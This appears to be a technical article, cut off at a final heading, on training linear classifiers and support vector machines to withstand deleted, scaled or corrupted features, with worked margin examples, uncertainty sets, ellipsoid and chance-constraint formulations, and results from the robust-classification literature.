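# Training linear and kernel classifiers to withstand deleted and manipulated features

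## Linear classifiers, support vector machines and inputs that change after training

A classifier sorts inputs into classes, such as spam and legitimate email, handwritten 4s and 9s, or patients with and without a disease. It is usually fitted to a training set of labelled examples, on the assumption that later inputs will resemble them. Later inputs often differ, because spammers reword their messages, camera pixels fail, and patients arrive without some of the tests in the training records.

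From about 2002 to 2012, researchers in machine learning and optimization developed methods for training classifiers, mostly linear classifiers and support vector machines, to withstand changes to their inputs after training. These methods limit the changes that an input may undergo, then choose the classifier that performs best when every training example undergoes the most damaging change within that limit. For linear classifiers, a computer can often solve the resulting problem to a proven optimum.

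### Scores, margins and the support vector machine

A feature is one coordinate of the input vector x, such as the count of a word, the brightness of a pixel or the result of a blood test. The label y is +1 or −1. A linear classifier has one weight for each feature, together the weight vector w, and a constant b, the bias. Its score is

f(x) = w·x + b = Σⱼ wⱼxⱼ + b

and the sign of the score is the prediction. The margin of an example is y·f(x), the label times the score. It is positive when the prediction is right, and larger when the prediction is more secure. (Many texts also use "margin" for the width of the gap between two classes, which is a different quantity.) The hinge loss turns the margin into a penalty:

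hinge loss = max(0, 1 − y·f(x))

A margin of 3 gives a hinge loss of 0, a margin of 0.4 gives 0.6, and a margin of −2 gives 3. A wrong prediction has a loss of at least 1, so the total hinge loss is at least the number of errors.

The soft-margin support vector machine comes from Cortes and Vapnik (1995), in *Support-Vector Networks*. Earlier versions required a boundary that separated the training classes perfectly, which real data seldom permit. Minimizing the number of training errors directly is in general NP-complete, meaning that nobody knows an efficient algorithm for it. Cortes and Vapnik therefore penalized how far each example falls short of a margin of 1. In its now usual form the problem is

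minimize over w, b: ½‖w‖² + C Σᵢ max(0, 1 − yᵢ(w·xᵢ + b))

where i runs over the training examples and ‖w‖ is the L2 norm, the ordinary length of the weight vector. The first term is the regularization, a penalty on large weights that discourages the classifier from fitting accidents of the training sample. The constant C sets the exchange rate between the two terms: a large C buys a closer fit with larger weights.

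A kernel classifier is also linear, but in a different space from the inputs. A fixed map Φ sends each input to a point in a kernel feature space, where the classifier draws a flat boundary that is usually curved in the input space. Cortes and Vapnik noted that the feature space may need a billion dimensions for polynomials of degree 4 or 5 on 200 input features, and some kernels correspond to infinitely many dimensions. Hofmann, Schölkopf and Smola (2008) explain in *Kernel Methods in Machine Learning* that nobody has to compute in this space, because a kernel function k(x, x′) = Φ(x)·Φ(x′) gives the dot product of two mapped points directly from the inputs. The score becomes a weighted sum of kernel values, Σᵢ αᵢyᵢk(xᵢ, x) + b, with one coefficient αᵢ per training example. However, deletion and corruption happen to the input x, and removing one word or pixel can change many coordinates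 of Φ(x) at once, which makes kernel classifiers harder to protect than linear ones.

### Why one heavy weight is a liability

Suppose a spam message contains "hurricane" and four other suspicious words, and each of the five is a feature with value 1. One filter has a weight of 3 on "hurricane", 0.25 on each of the others and a bias of −1. A second filter has a weight of 0.8 on all five words and the same bias. Both give the message a score of 3, with no hinge loss. If the spammer leaves out "hurricane", the first filter's score drops to 0 and its hinge loss rises to 1, while the second filter's score is still 2.2. The second filter has dense weights, which spread the decision over many features so that no small group of them determines it.

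The word comes from *Nightmare at Test Time* (Globerson and Roweis, 2006), which gives it as an example of a keyword that predicts spam well in the training set but may be absent from later mail. The paper raises the same worry about face recognition, where a few camera pixels may die over the years and a classifier that relied on one of them would lose much of its accuracy. *Learning to classify with missing and corrupted features* (Dekel, Shamir and Xiao, 2009) gives a medical example. The people who assemble the training set make sure to run every test on every patient, but in the clinic, insurance policies cover different tests, and a contaminated blood sample replaces several features with noise while leaving the rest intact.

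Ordinary regularization gives partial protection. In the toy example, the L2 penalty favours the second filter, whose squared weights sum to 3.2, compared with 9.25 for the first. This preference holds when the features are about equally informative but weakens when one is much more informative than the rest. In the extreme case Dekel and colleagues describe, one feature always equals the label, and training with an L2 penalty will probably put most of the weight on it. An L1 penalty, on the sum of the absolute weights, protects less because it tends to set many weights to exactly zero. Globerson and Roweis objected more generally that regularization spreads weight without accounting for which features might disappear or how much damage their loss would do.

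The clinic's missing tests are neither chosen to defeat the classifier nor purely random. Dekel and colleagues argued that a classifier trained to tolerate an adversary will certainly cope with less deliberate noise. This is true as long as the noise stays within the limits set for the adversary, because the worst permitted change does at least as much damage as any other. However, such training may reduce accuracy on intact inputs to guard against combinations of missing features that never occur.

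### Changes at test time and corrupted training data

In all of these cases, the training set is sound and the input changes afterwards. Most earlier work on "noise-robust learning" dealt with errors in the training set itself, a topic Dekel and colleagues call "entirely orthogonal" to theirs. Learning from such data requires working out which examples to trust, since some may be mislabelled or planted. When inputs change only at test time, the training data can be trusted, but a classifier that fits them perfectly can still fail in use. The soft-margin support vector machine allows for some training errors, which helps with stray training points but not with a keyword that later disappears.

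In the lecture slides *Robust Convex Optimization in Classification Problems*, El Ghaoui (2002) surrounded each training point with a small region and treated the point's true position within it as unknown. The region can represent either measurement error in the training data or changes to inputs after training, and the calculation is the same. The method covers only bounded shifts of features and does not address wrong labels.

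### FeatureBoost and the game-theoretic spam filter

*FeatureBoost* (O'Sullivan, Langford and colleagues, 2000) provided an early framework for the test-time problem. Its motivating example was ALVINN, a neural network that steered a car. ALVINN had learned to follow the edges of the road, so it had trouble on bridges and in tunnels, where the edges disappear, although it could have used centre lines or other traffic instead. The paper defines a set of classifiers as k-robust if at least one of them still has a low error whichever k features are corrupted. Building such a set by brute force takes one training run for every group of k features, which is infeasible when k is more than a few.

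FeatureBoost is a heuristic that trains a series of models. It measures how much each model depends on each feature by swapping in values from other examples, then trains the next model with some of the heavily used features removed. It combines the models' predictions by a vote that gives more weight to the more accurate models. O'Sullivan and colleagues tested it on congressional voting records, pneumonia patients and a synthetic problem, corrupting a random share of the features in each test case. FeatureBoost generally improved on its base learners by more than two other ensemble methods did. The gain was largest for decision trees, which rely on few features, and smallest for nearest-neighbour classifiers, which already use all of them.

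The method had no theoretical guarantees, and random corruption is a milder test than a deliberate attack. In a side experiment relevant to all the later work, the team corrupted the training examples and applied AdaBoost, a standard method of combining models. The resulting classifier did well when the test data had the same kind of corruption but could do badly when the kind differed.

Spammers choose which features to corrupt. Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues (2004), in *Adversarial Classification*, treated spam filtering as a game between a classifier and an adversary who can alter spam but not legitimate mail. They pointed out that methods for data that drift over time do not account for drift that depends on the classifier, as it does with spam. Their filter was naive Bayes, then the standard choice for spam, which adds up one term of evidence per word.

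In the simplest version, each word added to a message lowers the spammer's utility by 1 and getting the message through raises it by 20, so adding up to 20 words can be worthwhile. The spammer looks for the changes that make the message look legitimate with the smallest loss of utility. For each incoming message, the filter then estimates how likely it is that a spammer would have produced exactly that text by disguising a different message.

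On a collection of email from a linguistics mailing list, the ordinary filter missed 94 of 481 spam messages before any tampering and all 481 after the simulated spammer added words. The adversary-aware filter missed 93 and blocked no legitimate mail. When the spammer replaced words with synonyms instead, the ordinary filter missed 408 and the adversary-aware filter missed 164.

These are large effects, but the simulated spammer followed the strategy that the filter was designed to counter, and the filter was given the spammer's costs. The spammer also had complete knowledge of the filter, an assumption that Lowd and Meek called unrealistic in *Adversarial Learning*. When Dalvi and colleagues ran the game for several rounds of word-adding, it did not stabilize. Words that got spam past the filter in one round stopped working in the next, dropped out of use, and then worked again.

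### The minimax training problem

Robust optimization offered a way to avoid predicting the opponent's costs. This branch of mathematics looks for decisions that hold up under every value that uncertain data might take within a stated set. It entered classification with work such as that of Lanckriet, El Ghaoui and colleagues (2002), in *A Robust Minimax Approach to Classification*, who minimized the worst-case probability of error when only the mean and covariance of each class are known. Applied to changing inputs and the hinge loss, the same approach gives the problem at the centre of this subject:

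minimize over w, b: ½‖w‖² + C Σᵢ max over δᵢ in Uᵢ of max(0, 1 − yᵢ(w·(xᵢ + δᵢ) + b))

Here δᵢ is the change to example i, and the uncertainty set Uᵢ contains the changes the adversary may make to that example. A budget limits the size of Uᵢ, for instance by setting a maximum number of deleted features or a bound ε on the length of δᵢ. Deleting feature j means setting δᵢⱼ = −xᵢⱼ. If only spam can change, Uᵢ contains only zero for each legitimate message. If Uᵢ contains only zero for every example, the problem reduces to the ordinary support vector machine. The inner maximization finds the most damaging δᵢ for a fixed classifier, and the resulting loss is the worst-case loss. Some later methods replace ½‖w‖² with a different restriction on the weights.

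A minimization like this one, whose objective contains a maximization, is called a minimax problem. Globerson and Roweis, whose FDROP method covers the deletion of K features per example, described it as a two-player game in which one player picks the weights and the other sees them and picks the deletions. This model therefore also assumes that the attacker has perfect knowledge, but the assumption does less harm than in the spam game. An attacker who knows less can do no more damage within Uᵢ, so the assumption makes the guarantee pessimistic but not false. The guarantee does not cover changes outside Uᵢ.

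Convexity makes the problem manageable. A function is convex if the straight line between any two points on its graph never runs below the graph, as with a bowl. A convex problem minimizes such a function over a region without dents or holes, so any solution that small adjustments cannot improve is the best overall. For one fixed change δᵢ, the hinge loss is convex in the weights. The maximum of any collection of convex functions is also convex, so the worst-case loss is convex for any uncertainty set, though it may still be hard to compute. El Ghaoui warns in his slides that robust versions of convex problems stay convex, but whether they can be solved efficiently depends on the set.

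Duality is the main tool for removing the inner maximization. Every maximization problem has a companion minimization, its dual, whose value is never lower. For linear programs with a finite optimum, and for many other convex problems, the two values are equal. Replacing the inner maximization with its dual therefore leaves a single minimization over the weights and some new variables. The result is called the robust counterpart, an ordinary optimization problem with the same solution as the minimax problem. It can be far smaller than a program with a separate constraint for every possible change, which would be too large to solve when deleting 10 features out of 1,000, since there are about 2.6 × 10²³ ways to do so. Dekel and colleagues used duality to replace such a list with a set of constraints for each example whose size is proportional to the number of features.

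The form of the robust counterpart decides which solver it needs. Four classes recur, listed here from usually cheapest to usually most expensive:

- A linear program has a linear objective and linear constraints.
- A quadratic program adds a convex quadratic term to the objective. The ordinary support vector machine belongs here.
- A second-order cone program also allows constraints in which a linear expression bounds the length of a vector.
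- A semidefinite program has a matrix among its unknowns and requires that matrix to be positive semidefinite, the matrix version of "not negative".

Solvers handle all four in polynomial time, so the work grows as a power of the problem's size rather than exponentially. The order is a rule of thumb, and a problem's size and structure can change it. Lanckriet and colleagues arrived at a second-order cone program and described its complexity as close to that of the support vector machine's quadratic program.

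## Stating what the adversary may change and computing the worst case

For a linear classifier, the inner maximization is often short enough to do by hand. The hinge loss never rises when the margin rises, so the most damaging change is the one that leaves the lowest margin. After a change δ, the margin of an example is

y(w·(x + δ) + b) = y(w·x + b) + y(w·δ)

The first term on the right is the clean margin, which the adversary cannot affect. Subtracting the most that a permitted change can take away gives

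worst-case margin = clean margin − max over δ in U of (−y(w·δ))

and the worst-case hinge loss is max(0, 1 − worst-case margin). The bias counts towards the clean margin but plays no part in the maximization.

For example, a linear classifier with weights w = (2, 1, 1, −0.5) and no bias might receive a spam message with four features, x = (1, 1, 1, 1), and label y = +1. Each feature contributes y·wⱼxⱼ to the margin, so the contributions are 2, 1, 1 and −0.5 and the clean margin is 3.5. The fourth feature counts as evidence that the message is legitimate.

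### Changes limited by a norm

The simplest uncertainty sets bound a norm of δ. The L-infinity norm is the largest absolute change to any one feature, the L1 norm is the sum of the absolute changes, and the L2 norm is the ordinary length of δ. The calculations below all use a budget of ε = 0.4.

An L-infinity budget of 0.4 lets the adversary move each feature by up to 0.4, independently of the others. The adversary therefore lowers the three features with positive weights by 0.4 each and raises the fourth by 0.4. The message becomes (0.6, 0.6, 0.6, 1.4), and its margin falls by 1.8 to 1.7. This drop equals the budget times the sum of the absolute weights, 0.4 × 4.5.

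An L1 budget limits the total absolute change across all the features. Changing feature j by one unit can reduce the margin by |wⱼ|, so the adversary uses the whole budget on the feature with the largest absolute weight. Lowering the first feature by 0.4 reduces the margin by 0.4 × 2 = 0.8, to 2.7.

For an L2 budget, the worst case follows from the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, which states that the dot product of two vectors never exceeds the product of their lengths and equals that product when they point the same way. The adversary therefore changes each feature in proportion to its weight, here by (−0.32, −0.16, −0.16, +0.08). The length of w is 2.5, so the margin falls by 0.4 × 2.5 = 1, from 3.5 to 2.5.

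All three results are the budget times a norm of the weights. *Robustness and Regularization of Support Vector Machines* (Xu, Caramanis and Mannor, 2008) uses the general definition, in which the dual norm of w is the largest value that w·δ can take when δ has a norm of at most 1. L1 and L-infinity are duals of each other, and L2 is its own dual. The label drops out because −δ is a permitted change whenever δ is.

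Dividing the clean margin by the dual norm gives the budget at which the margin reaches zero. In the example, this budget is 1.4 for L2, about 0.78 for L-infinity and 1.75 for L1. In *Bridging the Gap Between Adversarial Robustness and Optimization Bias*, Faghri, Gowal and colleagues (2021) build on this relation to avoid fixing ε in advance. They use an existing definition from robust optimization, the maximally robust classifier, which withstands the largest ε without misclassifying any training example. It exists only if some classifier separates the training classes perfectly, so when the classes overlap, someone still has to choose a budget or allow some errors.

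Norm balls are convenient, but they can contain impossible inputs, such as a message that contains a word 0.6 times. The guarantee may therefore be more pessimistic than necessary.

### Ellipsoids for unequal and related errors

A norm ball with one ε treats a change of 0.4 as equally plausible in every feature. If one feature is a patient's age in years and another is the concentration of a hormone, that makes little sense. An ellipsoid allows a different range for each feature and can also represent errors that tend to occur together. In Shivaswamy, Bhattacharyya and Smola (2006), in *Second Order Cone Programming Approaches for Handling Missing and Uncertain Data*, the set consists of all changes for which

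δᵀΣ⁻¹δ ≤ γ²

The matrix Σ, usually a covariance matrix, determines the ellipsoid's shape, and γ determines its size. Stretching the axes turns the ellipsoid into a sphere and the problem into the L2 case, so a change can reduce the margin by at most γ√(wᵀΣw).

Suppose the errors are unrelated and the ellipsoid reaches 0.8 along the first feature, 0.4 along the second and third, and 0.2 along the fourth. Multiplying each reach by the absolute value of its weight gives 1.6, 0.4, 0.4 and 0.1. The square root of the sum of their squares, 1.7, is the largest possible reduction in the margin, which leaves 1.8. If the reaches are instead 0.2, 0.4, 0.4 and 0.8, the reduction is only 0.8 and the margin is 2.7, because the noisiest feature now has the smallest weight.

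Xu and colleagues use the same idea to explain the common practice of rescaling all features to roughly equal variance before training, which often improves results. They interpret this as assuming that the noise, in the original units, lies within an ellipsoid.

### Deleted and scaled features

Deleting feature j removes its contribution y·wⱼxⱼ. To find the worst K deletions, the adversary sorts the contributions and removes the K largest, which is the rule Globerson and Roweis derived for FDROP. There is no need to compare every set of K features. In the example, the margin falls from 3.5 to 1.5 after one deletion, 0.5 after two and −0.5 after three. Deleting the fourth feature as well would raise the margin to 0, so an adversary with four deletions uses only three. (The FDROP formula requires exactly K deletions, but this matters only for an example with fewer than K positive contributions.)

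Unlike the loss under a norm budget, the loss from deletions depends on both the weights and the input. For example, a heavy weight on a word adds no risk for a message that does not contain it. Globerson and Roweis illustrated the worst deletions for 784-pixel images of handwritten digits, with K = 50 pixels deleted. The deletions made a five look much like a three and an eight much like a five, so a budget of that size comes close to changing which digit the image shows.

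Besides deleting words, a spammer can repeat words that make a message look innocent. *Convex Learning with Invariances*, by Teo, Globerson and colleagues, covers both with FSCALE, which lets the adversary multiply up to K features by factors between a lower limit l and an upper limit u. Setting l = 0 and u = 1 gives deletion. Shrinking a feature with a positive contribution c lowers the margin by up to (1 − l)c, and inflating one with a negative contribution lowers it by up to (u − 1)|c|. The adversary makes the K changes that lower the margin most. To find them, the paper's algorithm sorts the contributions and repeatedly compares the two ends of the list, so its running time grows only slightly faster than the number of features.

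With limits of 0.5 and 1.5 and all four features open to change, the first three contributions shrink to 1, 0.5 and 0.5, the fourth grows to −0.75, and the margin falls from 3.5 to 1.25. Inflating the fourth feature accounts for 0.25 of the 2.25 lost, and its share grows quickly with the upper limit. Teo and colleagues settled on K = 10, l = 0.5 and u = 8 for their spam filter. With those factors, changing the fourth feature alone would reduce the example's margin from 3.5 to 0.

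Deletion and scaling both multiply feature values, so they leave zeros unchanged and cannot model an adversary who adds a word that the original message lacks. To model insertion, the set of allowed changes must include additions, for example through an L1 budget on changes to word counts or a rule that up to K absent features may appear.

### The same margin with different weights

A second classifier with weights w′ = (1.25, 1.25, 1, 0) also gives the message a clean margin of 3.5. The table compares the two.

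| Permitted change | Most it can take from the margin | Worst-case margin, w | Worst-case margin, w′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| L2 ball, ε = 0.4 | ε × L2 norm of the weights | 2.5 | 2.69 |
| L-infinity ball, ε = 0.4 | ε × L1 norm of the weights | 1.7 | 2.1 |
| L1 ball, ε = 0.4 | ε × L-infinity norm of the weights | 2.7 | 3.0 |
| Ellipsoid reaching 0.8, 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2 | γ√(wᵀΣw) | 1.8 | 2.31 |
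| 1 deletion | Largest contribution | 1.5 | 2.25 |
| 2 deletions | Sum of the 2 largest contributions | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| 3 deletions | Sum of the 3 largest contributions | −0.5 | 0 |
| All features scaled by 0.5 to 1.5 | Half the sum of the absolute contributions | 1.25 | 1.75 |

The second classifier does better in every row where the adversary makes a change, and its hinge loss is still zero after two deletions. It has no negative weight for the adversary to exploit, and its largest weight is smaller than the first classifier's.

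A classifier that withstands one kind of change may not withstand another. A third classifier with all its weight on the first feature, (3.5, 0, 0, 0), also has a clean margin of 3.5. Its worst-case margin against the L-infinity budget is 2.1, the same as that of w′, because both sets of absolute weights sum to 3.5. But deleting the first feature reduces its margin to 0. In this example, dense weights are therefore better against an adversary who deletes a few features, but no better against one who changes every feature slightly.

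### Choices in defining the set

Besides the form of the change, the model must specify whether the adversary picks a separate change for each example or one change for all of them. Spammers can reword each message differently, which calls for separate changes, whereas a dead pixel is missing from every picture the camera takes. Globerson and Roweis also considered a single change shared by all examples, which they called uniform feature deletion, and noted that it is less pessimistic.

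To see why, add a second spam message, (0, 2, 1, 1), with a clean margin of 2.5 under w. If the adversary may delete a different pair of features from each message, the worst-case hinge losses are 0.5 and 1.5, for a total of 2. If it must delete the same pair from both, the most damaging choice is the second and third features, and the total is 1.5.

The common change is harder to compute, however. Sorting no longer works, because a deletion that hurts one example may help another or make no difference. Globerson and Roweis found no method more efficient than trying every set, and in their experiments K often had to be around 10. For a 28-by-28 image, that would mean trying about 2 × 10²² sets. Separate deletions are therefore a practical substitute even for dead pixels, although the classifier must then also guard against failures that no single camera could produce. They are also a more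 natural model if the pictures come from many cameras with different faults.

The modeler must also choose whether each example has its own budget or the whole sample shares one. Xu and colleagues call the set of changes allowed by separate budgets a box-type uncertainty set, and criticize it for allowing the worst case to happen to many examples at once. If 1,000 examples share a total budget of 0.4, the smallest box-type set that covers every possibility gives each of them 0.4, or 400 altogether. Separate budgets suit deliberate attacks, since one spammer's rewording does not limit how much another can reword. A shared budget is more realistic for ordinary noise, which seldom changes every example by the maximum amount at once, and it is closely linked to ordinary regularization.

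The changes may also apply to one class or both. In spam filtering, only spam changes, so training the classifier to withstand the same changes in legitimate mail may reduce its accuracy for no benefit. But a failing sensor affects sick and healthy patients alike. Teo and colleagues let the permitted changes depend on the label, including when there is no attacker. For example, a 0 or an 8 is still the same digit when mirrored, but a 2 is not.

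Limiting the number of deletions treats all features as equally easy to remove. Dekel and colleagues instead give feature j a value vⱼ and limit the total value that the adversary may remove. They use the value to represent the feature's importance to the task, judged before training, but it could also represent the effort of removing the feature. Suppose the first feature in the example has a value of 3, the others have a value of 1, and the limit is 2. The adversary then can't remove the first feature, and the worst-case margin is 1.5, compared with 0.5 for two unrestricted deletions. Unequal values suit a clinic where every patient has a blood-pressure reading but few have a scan. However, setting them requires prior knowledge, and setting a value too high leaves the classifier unprotected against losing a fragile feature. Unequal values also make the worst case harder to find, because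 the total value of the most damaging features may exceed the limit.

Finally, "deleted" can mean several things. Globerson and Roweis mention features known to be unavailable, features that take random values and features set to a constant, and they chose the constant zero. Zero is a natural choice for an omitted word or a dark pixel, but it makes no sense for a body temperature in degrees Celsius. The effect of deletion also depends on how the data are coded. If a feature's average has been subtracted from its values, zero means an average value and deletion does less damage.

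When missing values are marked as missing, the remaining features often allow a reasonable estimate of them. Shivaswamy and colleagues fill in this estimate and surround it with an ellipsoid that extends only along the missing features. If the estimate for the first feature in the example is 1, with a possible error of 0.3 either way, the worst-case margin is 2.9, compared with 1.5 when the feature is set to zero. This larger margin relies on the missing values being marked and on the relations between features staying as they were in the training data.

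A broken sensor may report a false value with no sign of a fault. Mesterharm, Izmailov and colleagues (2019), in *Subspace Methods That Are Resistant to a Limited Number of Features Corrupted*, therefore let the adversary set a limited number of features to any value and choose differently for each example. They argue that this also suits categories, such as a country or a file type, which have no natural measure of a small change. If the first feature in the example can take any value from −1 to 1, the adversary sets it to −1 and the margin drops to −0.5, the same margin as after setting three features to zero.

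If the adversary can set a feature to any value, a single linear classifier has no defence, because changing any feature with a nonzero weight can move the score as far as the adversary wants. Mesterharm and colleagues instead use a majority vote among classifiers that use different features. With 900 features divided among nine classifiers, four corrupted features can affect at most four votes. The other five classifiers still form a correct majority if they are all right, although each uses only 100 features.

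Real situations seldom match one set exactly. A larger set that contains all the real changes keeps the guarantee valid but lowers the worst-case margin. For instance, an L1 ball with a budget of 2 contains every pair of deletions from the example message, but the worst-case margin over the ball is −0.5 instead of 0.5. The table below gives a reasonable starting point for four common situations.

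| Situation | Permitted change | Who and what it affects | Most it can take from the margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensor failure | Up to K features become zero; if false readings are possible, they take any value in the sensor's range | Both classes; one change for all inputs from the same device, or separate changes as a solvable substitute | Sum of the K largest contributions; for false readings, sum of the K largest drops within the range |
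| Reworded spam | Up to K word counts change by factors between l and u, with l = 0 if words can disappear | Spam only; a separate change and budget for each message | Sum of the K largest effects of shrinking or inflating a count |
| Padded malware, where the attacker adds harmless-looking content and keeps the working code | Up to K absent features appear, and none disappear | Malware only; a separate change and budget for each program | Sum of the K largest drops from adding an absent feature |
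| Measurement error | An ellipsoid if the covariance of the errors is available; an L-infinity ball if only a common maximum error is | Both classes; a shared budget if errors are unlikely to do their worst to every example | γ√(wᵀΣw) for the ellipsoid; ε × L1 norm of the weights for the L-infinity ball |

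## Training when each input is known only up to a region or a covariance

For a fixed classifier, an error confined to an ellipsoid lowers the margin by at most γ√(wᵀΣw). In training, the weights w are unknown, and each example may have its own ellipsoid. The ellipsoid is short along a feature measured five times and long along one whose value was guessed from the other features.

### An ellipsoid around each example

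Let x̄ᵢ be the recorded or estimated value of example i, and let Σᵢ and γᵢ set the shape and size of the ellipsoid around it. Shivaswamy and colleagues write the hinge loss of each example as the smallest value of a slack variable ξᵢ ≥ 0 that satisfies yᵢ(w·xᵢ + b) ≥ 1 − ξᵢ. They then require the inequality to hold for every xᵢ in the ellipsoid with the same ξᵢ, so the smallest allowed ξᵢ is the worst-case loss.

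That makes infinitely many constraints per example. To reduce them to one, write x = x̄ᵢ + Σᵢ^½v, where Σᵢ^½ is the symmetric matrix whose square is Σᵢ and the length of v is at most γᵢ. The margin becomes

yᵢ(w·x̄ᵢ + b) + yᵢ(Σᵢ^½w)·v

By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the second term is never below −γᵢ‖Σᵢ^½w‖, and it reaches that value when v has length γᵢ and points directly against yᵢΣᵢ^½w. The infinitely many constraints therefore hold exactly when this one does:

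yᵢ(w·x̄ᵢ + b) ≥ 1 − ξᵢ + γᵢ‖Σᵢ^½w‖

The length ‖Σᵢ^½w‖ equals √(wᵀΣᵢw). The inequality is a second-order cone constraint, which is convex as long as γᵢ is not negative. Training minimizes ½‖w‖² + C Σᵢξᵢ subject to one such constraint per example.

In an ordinary support vector machine, the weight vector w is a weighted sum of training examples. Shivaswamy and colleagues show that each uncertain example instead enters the sum through the point in its ellipsoid with the lowest margin. The result resembles a support vector machine trained on the adversary's version of the data, but that version can't be determined in advance because the lowest-margin points depend on w.

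Interior-point solvers approach the optimum through the inside of the permitted region, and the computation they need depends on the number and size of the constraints. Each uncertain example adds a cone constraint, and a full covariance matrix for a 784-pixel image has 614,656 entries. A matrix that covers only a few missing features, or treats all errors as unrelated, requires much less computation.

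### The probability behind the ellipsoid's size

The derivation does not specify γ. One way to set it is to treat the input as random, with mean x̄ and covariance Σ, and require that its margin be at least 1 − ξ with probability at least η. This is called a chance constraint. Nothing else about the distribution is known, so the constraint must hold for every distribution with that mean and covariance.

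Only the margin matters, and it is a single number s with mean m = y(w·x̄ + b) and standard deviation σ = √(wᵀΣw). The question is how often s can fall t or more below its mean. For any u ≥ 0, s ≤ m − t implies (m − s + u)² ≥ (t + u)². Markov's inequality says that a non-negative quantity reaches a level a with probability at most its mean divided by a. The mean of (m − s + u)² is σ² + u², so

Pr(s ≤ m − t) ≤ (σ² + u²)/(t + u)²

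The choice u = σ²/t makes the right side smallest and gives σ²/(σ² + t²). This must not exceed 1 − η, which means

t ≥ σ√(η/(1 − η))

The chance constraint is therefore the ellipsoid constraint with γ = √(η/(1 − η)), which is 3 at η = 0.9. The factor cannot be smaller, because some distributions reach the bound. For example, a margin that is 3 standard deviations below its mean one time in ten, and a third of a standard deviation above it otherwise, has the required mean and variance.

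Normally distributed noise needs much less. The factor is then the point below which a standard normal variable falls with probability η, about 1.28 at η = 0.9. (Readers of the 2006 paper should know that its κ is the probability of failure in some formulas and of success in others.)

In the four-feature example, w = (2, 1, 1, −0.5) has length 2.5. Independent noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 in each feature gives the margin a standard deviation of 0.25 around its clean value of 3.5. The table shows the level that the margin reaches with probability η.

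| Probability η | Factor, any distribution | Margin reached | Factor, normal noise | Margin reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 3.25 | 0 | 3.5 |
| 0.8 | 2 | 3.0 | 0.84 | 3.29 |
| 0.9 | 3 | 2.75 | 1.28 | 3.18 |
| 0.95 | 4.36 | 2.41 | 1.64 | 3.09 |
| 0.99 | 9.95 | 1.01 | 2.33 | 2.92 |

Requiring a probability of 99 percent uses up almost 2.5 units of margin when the distribution is unknown, and about 0.6 when the noise is normal. When only the mean and covariance are known, requiring very high probabilities soon leaves a classifier with little margin to spare.

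The ellipsoid need not contain a share η of the inputs. With four features and normal noise, the ellipsoid of size 1.28 contains only about 20 percent of them, yet the margin stays above 3.18 in 90 percent of cases, because errors that move an input away from the boundary do no harm. A chance constraint at 0.9 allows failure in one noise draw out of ten, and an adversary who chooses the error will choose one of those. Against an adversary, the same classifier is guaranteed only for errors within the ellipsoid.

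### Tests on data with missing values

The method was first applied to missing data, under the assumption of normal noise. In *A Second order Cone Programming Formulation for Classifying Missing Data* (2004), Bhattacharyya, Pannagadatta and Smola compared it with imputation, the usual practice of filling in an estimate and then treating it as an observation. Both approaches estimate a mean and covariance for each class with the EM algorithm, which alternates between filling in the gaps and re-estimating the mean and covariance. The robust method also keeps the uncertainty of each filled-in value. If a missing feature has a correlation of 0.8 with the one feature present, its remaining standard deviation is 0.6 of the original, and the ellipsoid shrinks to match.

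The team used three public datasets: Pima (768 examples, 8 features), Heart (270 examples, 13 features) and Ionosphere (351 examples, 34 features). They deleted half the features from either 50 or 90 percent of the examples and averaged the results over ten random versions of each dataset. The robust classifier had a marginally lower worst-case error than imputation when 50 percent of examples were incomplete, and the team called the improvement significant at 90 percent. Raising the required probability did not increase the ordinary error rate.

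Their worst-case measure reverses the prediction made for the centre of an example's ellipsoid whenever the boundary cuts that ellipsoid. If the centre was on the wrong side, the reversed prediction is right, and an insecure example counts as a success. The 2006 paper corrects this flaw by counting every example whose ellipsoid crosses the boundary as an error. It also reports a milder measure, the fraction of the ellipsoid's volume on the wrong side, along with the error after ordinary imputation.

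Shivaswamy and colleagues then trained classifiers to tell handwritten 3s from 8s after deleting 75 percent of the pixels from half of the training images. At test time, they deleted 75 percent of the pixels from every image. Over ten repetitions, the robust classifier beat imputation on all three measures. On Heart, Ionosphere and Sonar, with half the features missing from each test example, its error rate came very close to that of a classifier trained and tested on complete data, given a suitable γ. The paper plots test error over a range of γ, so the best value can be identified only from the test results, and a user would have to choose γ on separate data. All the deletions were random rather than chosen to do damage.

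### Features known only to lie in a range

Sometimes a feature's value is known only as a range, such as an age between 40 and 49 or a reading with a stated tolerance. El Ghaoui, Lanckriet and Natsoulis studied this case in a 2003 Berkeley technical report, *Robust Classification with Interval Data*. *Interval Data Classification under Partial Information* later applied chance constraints to it.

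Let cᵢ be the midpoint of example i's ranges and rᵢⱼ half the width of the range for feature j. Each feature can do its worst independently of the others, so the constraint is

yᵢ(w·cᵢ + b) ≥ 1 − ξᵢ + Σⱼ rᵢⱼ|wⱼ|

A standard substitution removes the nonlinear absolute values by replacing each |wⱼ| with a new variable tⱼ, subject to tⱼ ≥ wⱼ and tⱼ ≥ −wⱼ. All examples can share these variables, so the problem gains only one variable and two constraints per feature. It remains a quadratic program, like the ordinary support vector machine, but becomes a linear program if an L1 penalty replaces the L2 penalty.

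For ranges, Shivaswamy and colleagues also mention imposing the ordinary constraint at every corner of the region. If the inequality holds at the corners, it holds everywhere between them. This works for a region with few corners, but a box has 2ⁿ corners when n features are uncertain. The four-feature message would need 16 constraints, and an Ionosphere example with all 34 features uncertain would need about 17 billion.

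Ranges also allow a larger worst-case drop in the margin than ellipsoids of the same reach. If each feature of the message can be off by 0.3, which is three standard deviations of the noise above, the margin can fall by 0.3 × 4.5 = 1.35, to 2.15. With the ellipsoid that reaches 0.3 along each axis, it can fall by only 0.75. The ranges form a box, which allows all four errors to be extreme at once, whereas the ellipsoid limits them jointly. For equal weights on n features, the ratio between the two drops is √n, or 28 for a 784-pixel image. A box is the right choice when the errors can all be extreme at once, but it is too conservative when they are independent.

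*A Survey of Support Vector Machines with Uncertainties* (2015) describes polyhedral regions as the more general case. A polyhedron is any region with flat faces, so it can combine a range for each feature with a limit on the total change across features. Linear-programming duality again avoids the need to list the region's corners.

For regions with no convenient formula, Shivaswamy and colleagues suggest drawing random points from the region and training an ordinary support vector machine on all of them. A theorem of Calafiore and Campi gives a sufficient number of points. With four weights and a bias, about 330 points per example give 99 percent confidence that at most a tenth of the region, measured by the sampling distribution, violates the constraint. With 784 weights, the number rises to about 38,000 per image. The guarantee is also weak against an adversary, who can search for the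 points that violate the constraint.

### The minimax probability machine

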